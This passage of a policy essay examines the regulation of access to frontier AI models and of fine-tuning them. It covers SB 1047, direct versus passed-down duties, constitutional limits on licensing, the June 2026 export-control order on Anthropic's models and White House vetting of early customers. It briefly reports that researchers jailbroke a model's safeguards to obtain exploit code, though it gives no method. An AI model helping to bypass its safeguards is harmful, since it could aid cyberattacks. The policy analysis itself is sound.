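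The main proposals in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, concern model testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. This resembles a licence for the model, and developers would still choose their customers. The federal government has influenced that choice mainly through executive action, including an export-control order in June 2026 and Executive Order 14409.

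The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, revised its voluntary draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025. NIST asks developers to estimate how people might misuse a model and to match access to the safeguards they have. It treats limits on access as one of several safeguards. A standards body could base common vetting criteria on the draft, but the draft doesn't include any.

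### How SB 1047 would have treated fine-tuned models

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have set out more fully who is responsible for a customized model. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. A customer who fine-tuned one with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become a developer with its own duties. If the fine-tuning fell below either figure, the customized model would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it didn't create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

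For a model just above 10²⁶ operations, SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold was close to the EU's threshold of one third. The important difference is in how they treat smaller fine-tunes. In the EU, a small fine-tune creates no provider duties for the customer, and the original developer must address the danger from it as part of its general risk assessment. SB 1047 expressly made the original developer responsible for derivatives, which would have given hosts a strong reason to screen customers. Developers of open-weight models would have found this duty harder to meet.

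SB 1047 also required companies renting out computing power to check a customer's identity and business purpose, but only if the customer was buying enough computing power to train a covered model. An ordinary fine-tuning job would therefore not have triggered the requirement.

Governor Newsom objected in his veto message that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The objection applies to fine-tuning too, but legislators would still need a way to decide which small fine-tuning jobs to regulate.

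### Direct duties on customers or duties passed down by developers

A legislature can directly regulate customers who fine-tune a model, or it can make the original developer reduce the risks those customers create. Williams and colleagues compare these two approaches. They call such customers "downstream developers", a term that also covers people who modify a model in other ways, such as by adding tools.

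Direct duties would let a regulator act against a customer that had made a model dangerous, without waiting for the company that built it. Even a simple duty to register would help the regulator learn who modifies models and how. But there are many such customers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allowed some modifications, grew from over 1,000 organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by year's end. Compliance costs would burden small companies most, and customers who work through a host's interface may lack the access needed to find or fix a problem.

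Duties on the original developer involve far fewer companies and build on checks that many already do. A law could require developers to verify customers, monitor fine-tuning or forbid certain changes. But the regulator might then have no power over a customer that got past the developer's checks, and a developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that its main business is not allowed to do. Many of these measures would also be impractical for open-weight models.

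The biggest drawback of passed-down duties here is that they give developers more control over who may fine-tune. Williams and colleagues warn that developers might simply prohibit modifications, which would slow innovation and entrench their power. Developers already have an incentive to refuse doubtful customers, and fines for approving bad ones would strengthen it. A legislator who chose this route should also require written reasons for refusals and an outside appeal, at least for applicants who meet the published criteria.

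Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both groups, together with rules that make original developers plan for modification. They would add direct duties later if modified models caused enough harm despite these measures. So far, they found verifiable examples of such harm "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to trace harm to a particular modification. Their sketch of a direct rule would cover a customer only if

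1. the law already regulates the original model, and
2. the customer knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards, or had another reason to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk.

Such a customer would register with an authority and show either that its changes hadn't raised the risk too much or that it had added adequate protection. The vaccine firm training a model on toxicity data would probably qualify, because the model could become much more capable in a dangerous field. A hospital that accidentally weakened its model's refusals probably wouldn't, unless someone had warned it. The sketch therefore covers deliberate and foreseeable risks better than the accidental ones that fine-tuning experiments keep finding.

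### Constitutional limits on a US licence

A US law requiring a licence to fine-tune a model would raise constitutional questions about speech, delegated power and fair procedure. The Supreme Court has not settled these questions for fine-tuning, so the arguments rely on older cases about software, permits and agencies.

The free-speech objection to a licence is that it would be a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. US courts treat such requirements with great suspicion. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the government couldn't require a researcher to get a licence before publishing encryption source code, although the full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to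 exchange ideas. An opponent of licensing could add that a training file is usually text, which its author chooses to shape what the model will write.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the government would be regulating what a model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the law targeted the program's function. The comparison with *Bernstein* is weaker for a hosted model, since a customer who fine-tunes one doesn't publish any code. A licence based on whether the customized model could help someone build a weapon would therefore be easier to defend than one based on the opinions in the training file. A rule against files on certain subjects, such as virology, would fall in between.

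If courts did treat fine-tuning as speech, published criteria, deadlines and appeals would help a licensing law survive a First Amendment challenge, as well as making it more accountable. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, requires a quick decision and prompt review by a court. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a permit rule for newspaper racks that gave a mayor almost unlimited discretion.

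The delegation objection concerns who writes the criteria. Congress may let an agency fill in a law's details if it supplies an "intelligible principle", a fairly lenient test that the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A statute directing an agency to license fine-tuning that creates a serious risk of mass casualties would probably pass. An agency that claimed the same power under an old statute would have more trouble, because *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance.

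Giving binding power to a private standards body is riskier. The private administrator in *Consumers' Research* was acceptable because it worked under a federal agency's control. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court held that FINRA, the brokers' regulator, probably couldn't expel a firm before the government had reviewed the decision. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning an AI authority. If Congress gave it legal power to shut customers or hosts out of the market, a public agency would probably have to be able to review its decisions before they took effect. A voluntary standard without government backing wouldn't raise this problem.

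Due process, the right to fair procedure before the government takes away liberty or property, favours public control in one respect, because it binds governments but generally not private companies. A hospital refused permission to fine-tune a model may therefore have a constitutional right to a hearing if a regulator made the decision, but generally not if a developer did. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the government's interest and costs. An appeals court held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that, even where national security is at stake, a company forced to sell its wind farms should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it.

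The protection is weaker for first-time applicants. *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) requires a legitimate claim of entitlement, and hoping for a licence isn't enough. If a regulator revoked a customer's permission, that customer would have a much stronger case than one that had never received permission. Congress could narrow this gap by entitling anyone who meets the published criteria to a licence, which a rejected hospital could then try to enforce in court.

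## The June 2026 US export-control order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department overrode Anthropic's decision about who could use its two newest models, ordering it to deny all foreign nationals access. Within hours Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. The department used export controls, the laws that restrict which goods, software and technical information people may send abroad or give to foreigners. The order concerned the use of the models, and neither was on Amazon's list of models that customers could fine-tune, so any lesson for fine-tuning is an inference.

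### Release, shutdown and return

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 was for general use. Separate AI systems called classifiers detected risky requests, such as those about hacking or biology, and passed them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had the hacking safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic planned to widen that group in consultation with the US government.

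Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This covered transfers to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

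The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. R Street, a free-market think tank, reports that Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide by midnight. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could not block foreigners without also blocking Americans, whom the order did not cover.

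On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under export control. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June and that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

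Between the second and third letters, Lutnick controlled the whole access decision. The Commerce Department had made nationality the criterion, and he had approved the exceptions and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The less guarded model returned first, for approved users only, which suggests that the government cared at least as much about who had access as about what the model could do.

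A government can therefore stop access to a model within hours, at least if the developer hosts it. The shutdown also shows that a rule the developer can't apply selectively becomes a ban on everyone. A company that hosts fine-tuning jobs might be better able to apply the rule selectively, because it has far fewer customers and often knows who they are. But it would also need to know the nationality of each customer's employees before the order arrived.

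### How a private letter creates a licence requirement

An export licence is government permission for a particular export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. Companies can look up most of this in public rules.

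An "is informed" letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement that isn't in the public rules. The version that Lutnick used, in a regulation published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, works as follows:

1. BIS finds an unacceptable risk that certain exports will serve military intelligence in one of a set of listed countries, which include China, Russia and Venezuela.
2. It informs a company in writing that those exports now need a licence. The requirement binds that company immediately.
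3. The company must stop the exports or apply for a licence. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.
4. If the company exports without a licence, it faces penalties.

Federal agencies must normally publish a draft, invite comments and wait before making a rule, but BIS does not have to. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) reproduces the section in which Congress exempted most export-control functions from these requirements and from the usual right to challenge agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still argue that an order goes beyond what the statute allows, but it has a harder route to court than most regulated businesses.

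Other departments have little chance to object either. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so more departments are involved in granting a licence than in requiring one.

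Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The Anthropic letter was much broader. The regulation concerns military intelligence in listed countries, but the order also applied to a Canadian hospital. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was the first to use these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

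Lutnick also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed that section's requirements for interagency work and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). If those requirements apply, the department must meet them despite the exemption from ordinary rulemaking.

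### Whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export

The order was based on the assumption that letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as either a shipment or transmission out of the United States or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The rules call the second kind a deemed export. *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016) defines release as letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or exchanging such information in speech or writing.

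How well export-control law fits the order depends on whether the government thinks the weights, the model's answers or access itself is being exported. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the law fits the weights best because they are the technology. But ordinary users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees.

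Some of the models' answers might also qualify as technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop, produce or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein suggests this arguably includes answers that would help an adversary carry out a cyberattack. A contract summary would not qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter named the models and did not identify any dangerous answers.

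The remaining issue is access, where the Commerce Department's past statements support its critics. BIS issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on since. BSA (2023), a software industry group, quotes the first, in which BIS reasoned that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". DeButts (2014) explains that in the 2014 opinion BIS confirmed that letting a customer use controlled software only in the cloud does not export that software. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The vote suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although Congress sometimes passes laws to settle a doubt.

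The department's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could acquire some of a model's abilities through distillation, without seeing its weights. Distillation means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison helps users abroad less, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export.

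No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada that used Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. It dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented Legion. Under the existing rules, critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary prompts. But the order was effective despite its legal weakness, because Anthropic complied the same evening and the controls ended before any court could rule.

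### Foreign fine-tuning customers and customized weights

None of the published accounts of Lutnick's letters mentions fine-tuning. The following table is therefore an inference from the rules and the position the Commerce Department took in June. It shows whether an "is informed" letter could plausibly require a licence for four transactions, assuming BIS finds the necessary security risk.

| Transaction | If remote use is not an export | If remote use is an export |
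|---|---|---|
| A US host fine-tunes a model for a foreign customer and keeps the weights | Probably not | Yes |
| A US customer's foreign employees use its hosted customized model | Probably not | Yes |
| A US host sends the full customized weights abroad | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| A US host sends abroad only the small set of parameters that fine-tuning added | Unclear | Unclear |

Under the older BIS opinions, a host that runs a fine-tuning job for a foreign customer is supplying a computing service. But if using the original model is an export, it's hard to see why using a customized version would not be. A letter that named only the original might leave some doubt about customized versions, but the department could remove that doubt by naming them too.

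Sending customized weights abroad looks much more like an ordinary export, since a file leaves the country. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to JD Supra. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. No such general rule now covers a customized frontier model, but BIS could try to impose the same requirement on one developer by letter. It is less clear whether the added parameters alone count as controlled technology, because they are useless without the original model.

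The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also be able to restrict fine-tuning when nothing is exported. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) requires Americans to get a licence for specific activities that support certain foreign military-intelligence users. Under this rule, an American company might need a licence to fine-tune a model for Russian military intelligence even if the weights never left its computers, though it would not need one to do the same for a foreign hospital.

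A sudden order could hurt a fine-tuning customer more than an ordinary user. Someone who only writes prompts can switch to another developer's model the same day. A foreign hospital that has customized a hosted model can't move it to another provider. It could reuse its training file, but it would have to fine-tune a different model and test again.

### The case for a fast emergency power

Administration officials described the order as a response to an immediate danger. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards, and that the government had asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. The company was Amazon, and Anthropic said Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable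 5. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon operable. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited in his letter the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would exploit the models.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, gives the general argument for acting early, which is that a government can't take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for certainty may mean acting too late. Anthropic's launch announcement gives this some support. The company said that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, and that in a brief test of Fable 5, the British AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

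Anthropic's own tests make the finding that set off the order look less alarming. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

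Whether the finding justified a shutdown depends on what the government was trying to measure. Hoefer distinguishes between how much a model adds to what adversaries can already do and whether it has a dangerous capability at all. Anthropic's tests are strong evidence against the order under the first standard but hardly matter under the second, which would give the government grounds to restrict nearly every frontier model. Officials have a practical reason to prefer the second standard, because judging added risk requires detailed knowledge of every competing model.

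The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine programming. Nobody outside government can tell whether the 18 days also prevented an attack. The case doesn't show whether officials generally make better access decisions than developers, because it involves only one decision and most of the evidence is secret.

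### Cyber defenders and allies without access

The worldwide shutdown also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair security flaws. R Street quotes a cybersecurity researcher who had seen Amazon's findings and thought the order damaged national defence. Anthropic's other models kept running, which may have reduced the disruption. But the order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models it covered, and Rozenshtein notes that some of them might have been the researchers needed to fix the problem. The 26 June letter restored their access. An emergency order could exempt such people from the start.

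Allied governments learned that their access depended on a US official. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. The organizations that regained access on 26 June were all American. At the G7, governments discussed a scheme that would give trusted countries access to the most advanced models.

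Henna Virkkunen, the EU's executive vice-president for technology, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*). Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of internet traffic in 2013, compares the two episodes. After the leaks, foreign customers looked for alternatives to American technology, and distrust persisted even after Washington introduced new safeguards.

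Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, draw a similar lesson from satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and even its European allies built their own system, Galileo. A frontier model is harder to duplicate because few countries can afford to keep up with the leading developers. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore suggest that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and use open-weight models as a hedge.

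If foreign hospitals and companies move to open-weight models because they fear another shutdown, they can fine-tune those models without anyone's permission. An order meant to tighten control over dangerous abilities could then leave both the developer and the US government with less control over who fine-tunes models. So far the evidence for such a shift consists of warnings and plans, not measurements of what customers have done.

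### Undisclosed reasons and the threat of another letter

The four House members asked who had tested the models, whether other companies' models had the same capability, who could restore access and what criteria that person would use. Officials had a good reason not to publish a working method for getting round a model's safeguards, but they could have answered most of these questions without helping an attacker. Without answers, neither Anthropic nor its customers knew what would end the shutdown.

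Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the company was challenging that decision in court. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves the order was political. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its researchers' warning was not an obvious attempt to harm a rival. But if the department had published its criteria and applied them to every developer, people could have checked whether it treated Anthropic differently.

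In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. R Street wants lasting and predictable rules because any future administration could use the same power against a company it dislikes. Both positions are compatible with an emergency order that, unlike the June order, expires after a few days unless officials give reasons to an independent reviewer.

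The Commerce Department still has the power to issue export-control orders on models. At the July hearing, Kessler said developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. By the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, with no published export-control order.

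## Government approval of customers in the United States since June 2026

Ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, President Trump set out a voluntary process for the government to examine new models and help choose their first users. Over the next four months, the White House took over some of the companies' decisions about early customers, mostly through requests rather than law. Although these measures concern who may use a new model rather than who may fine-tune it, they are the best available test of whether public control over access becomes politicized, meaning that officials grant or refuse access for political reasons unrelated to the stated criteria.

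### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the full text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to design a framework with three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking abilities.
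2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select these trusted partners, organizations that may use the model before the public can.

The 30-day limit applies only to the government's early access. The order does not limit how long trusted partners may have exclusive access to a model. It states that the purpose of choosing partners is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it provides no eligibility criteria, application procedure or appeal. It also creates no rights that a rejected organization could enforce in court.

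The order's section on frontier models includes an express disclaimer that it does not authorize any mandatory licence or advance approval for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore impose export controls on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's wording.

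The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find risks. Officials may also lack the staff. The Brennan Center, a legal think tank, points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible for the testing process, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials.

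The order had some support from people who usually distrust regulation. PBS quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who called it a step in the right direction and was glad it was voluntary. But he also thought it was too vague about how the government would choose trusted partners, and called the NSA director's wide discretion a "dangerous precedent".

### OpenAI's preview for about 20 customers

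OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June but began with a small group of trusted partners instead. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company did so at the government's request, after officials had seen its plans and the models' capabilities. The announcement doesn't name the partners, explain how OpenAI chose them or tell other organizations how to apply.

Accounts differ on how much the government decided. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials only received a list. But AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that only roughly 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use the flagship model, Sol. Park's *The Federal Gate* quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government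 would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman had some interest in blaming the delay on Washington, but the memo's specific wording makes approval more likely than notification alone.

On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. OpenAI had objected from the start to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including cyber defenders.

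An organization left out of the preview had little chance of challenging the decision. Any formal refusal would have come from OpenAI, and due process requirements generally don't bind private companies. The organization would first have had to prove that officials had made the decision, without seeing the criteria or the list. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained to reporters that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access", with no law, process or oversight.

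### Gold Eagle and the White House's denial

In the June order, Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Its tasks did not include choosing customers. The White House, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, notes in *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), a set of requests for government records, that the clearinghouse rests on no new statutory authority.

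Three days later CNBC described a much larger role for it in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). An anonymous person familiar with the matter told CNBC that Gold Eagle would have the White House approve which companies could use new models. The government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future releases through company programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

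The evidence that Gold Eagle controls the partner list is weak. Quartz (2026) and The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeated the claim, but both relied on the CNBC report. There is much better evidence that officials have approved customers, whether through Gold Eagle or otherwise. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic announced on 30 June that it had restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations after the government approved them.

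The White House official's statement is therefore accurate about the executive order but misleading about practice. A developer could legally refuse a request to limit its customers, but after June a refusal could bring an export-control letter. In July, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded developers of the power to send such letters.

### A framework that few companies have read

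Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Axios learned its contents from people briefed on the White House's 4 August meetings with industry. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. After the briefings, it was still unclear who would count as a trusted partner and whether a foreign government could be one.

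The framework excludes open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*) and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The exemption has a practical justification, since the government can't choose who uses a model whose weights are already public, and many of the best such models are Chinese. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down". But the exemption also means that the government reviews only models whose developers already control access, not those that anyone can fine-tune.

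*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. More than two dozen organizations from left and right then asked Trump to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) accepts that national security may justify withholding some parts, but argues that the public should know the standards, requirements and structure. The signatories include the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, so the demand is not simply a partisan attack.

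On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the White House science office under the Freedom of Information Act, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It wants the framework's text, the names of participating companies, the terms of participation and the legal basis. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy argued that the records would lose their value within weeks, because new models were already going through the review and Congress was about to decide whether to renew legal protections that the government says Gold Eagle needs.

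The suit is about public records, so even winning it would not give any organization access to a model. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers and who may read it among the unanswered questions. There is no sign that the administration has published it since, or that any rejected customer has gone to court.

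### The partner list from September to November

In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership in the trusted-partner programme possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Organizations wanted to join but couldn't read the criteria for membership.

The best-documented case of an organization having to wait for new models at the government's request came in the same month. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested leading companies' models before release for years under voluntary agreements. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to Politico's account, as reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and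 described it as the policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure American systems first.

Anthropic did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to the British institute and announced that only a set of US organizations could use it. It said it was coordinating with the government to expand access to more American and foreign partners as quickly as possible. That coordination is hard to reconcile with the July statement that companies alone decide the scope of their releases. The restriction was also bad for safety, because a well-funded team of outside testers had to wait.

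On 29 September, six AI companies signed the White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and says it also covers board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Neither account mentions the choice of customers, so the accord seems to leave the partner list unchanged. An outside auditor might eventually check whether a company follows its own access rules.

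By November, Anthropic was again taking applications for its most restricted models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply through its Cyber Verification Program and life scientists through a separate programme. The company doesn't say whether officials see or approve the applicants. The table compares how five releases reached their first customers, based on what the companies and journalists have reported.

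| Model | First customers | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Partners in Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6, June | About 20 unnamed organizations | OpenAI, with government approval |
| Claude Mythos 5, on its partial return in June | Roughly 100 organizations | The Commerce Department approved the list |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | A set of US organizations | Anthropic, in coordination with the government |
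| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Vetted organizations, which can apply publicly | Anthropic; any government role is undisclosed |

Government control over customers was therefore strongest in June. By November it may have loosened, or it may have become less visible, because outsiders could not easily tell if a company was checking its applicants with officials in private.

### Security reasons for choosing early users

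The administration had grounds for caution. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol its most capable cybersecurity model yet. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI placed the model below its own "Critical" threshold for cyber risk, but acknowledged that such thresholds can't cover every way of combining a model with other tools.

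A staged release could help by giving defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same model. That benefit depends on who gets early access. In the June order, Trump told officials to help operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and mentioned rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The approved users of Mythos 5 were cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, which fits that purpose. Nobody outside OpenAI and the government can check whether the 20 organizations in the GPT-5.6 preview also do.

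Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that some secrecy in the process may be unavoidable. Foreign governments could learn from a published benchmark which hacking abilities the NSA worries about most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Criminals might also learn whose accounts to steal if partners were named during a preview.

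These reasons don't apply to everything the government has withheld. Publishing a requirement that partners run critical infrastructure, have a security team and report incidents would give attackers little help. The same is true of publishing partners' names after a model's general release, when partners no longer have special access. According to TechRadar, Protect Democracy is asking the court to stop agencies from withholding records that are not classified, so the government could still keep a classified benchmark secret if the suit succeeds.

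### Favouritism and the opportunity for it

To show that officials had politicized the list, someone would have to compare applicants who were alike on the stated criteria but differed in their politics. Suppose 40 equally qualified organizations applied, half of them had political ties to the administration, and officials approved 20. A neutral choice would give the connected organizations about ten places. The chance that they would get 15 or more by luck is

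P = [C(20,15)² + C(20,16)² + … + C(20,20)²] / C(40,20) ≈ 0.2%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k organizations from n. So even a list as short as OpenAI's could reveal strong favouritism. Mild favouritism would be harder to detect, because connected organizations would get 12 or more places by luck about 17% of the time. But nobody outside the process can make the comparison at all without the criteria, the applicants and the decisions.

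Much of the critics' case is therefore that officials could abuse the process. In two hypothetical examples from the Center for American Progress, the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while keeping the Democratic one out, or holds back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. No published account shows that either has happened, or that any named applicant was refused for its politics. The argument is still serious, because such a decision would probably stay hidden in a process with no public criteria and no appeal.

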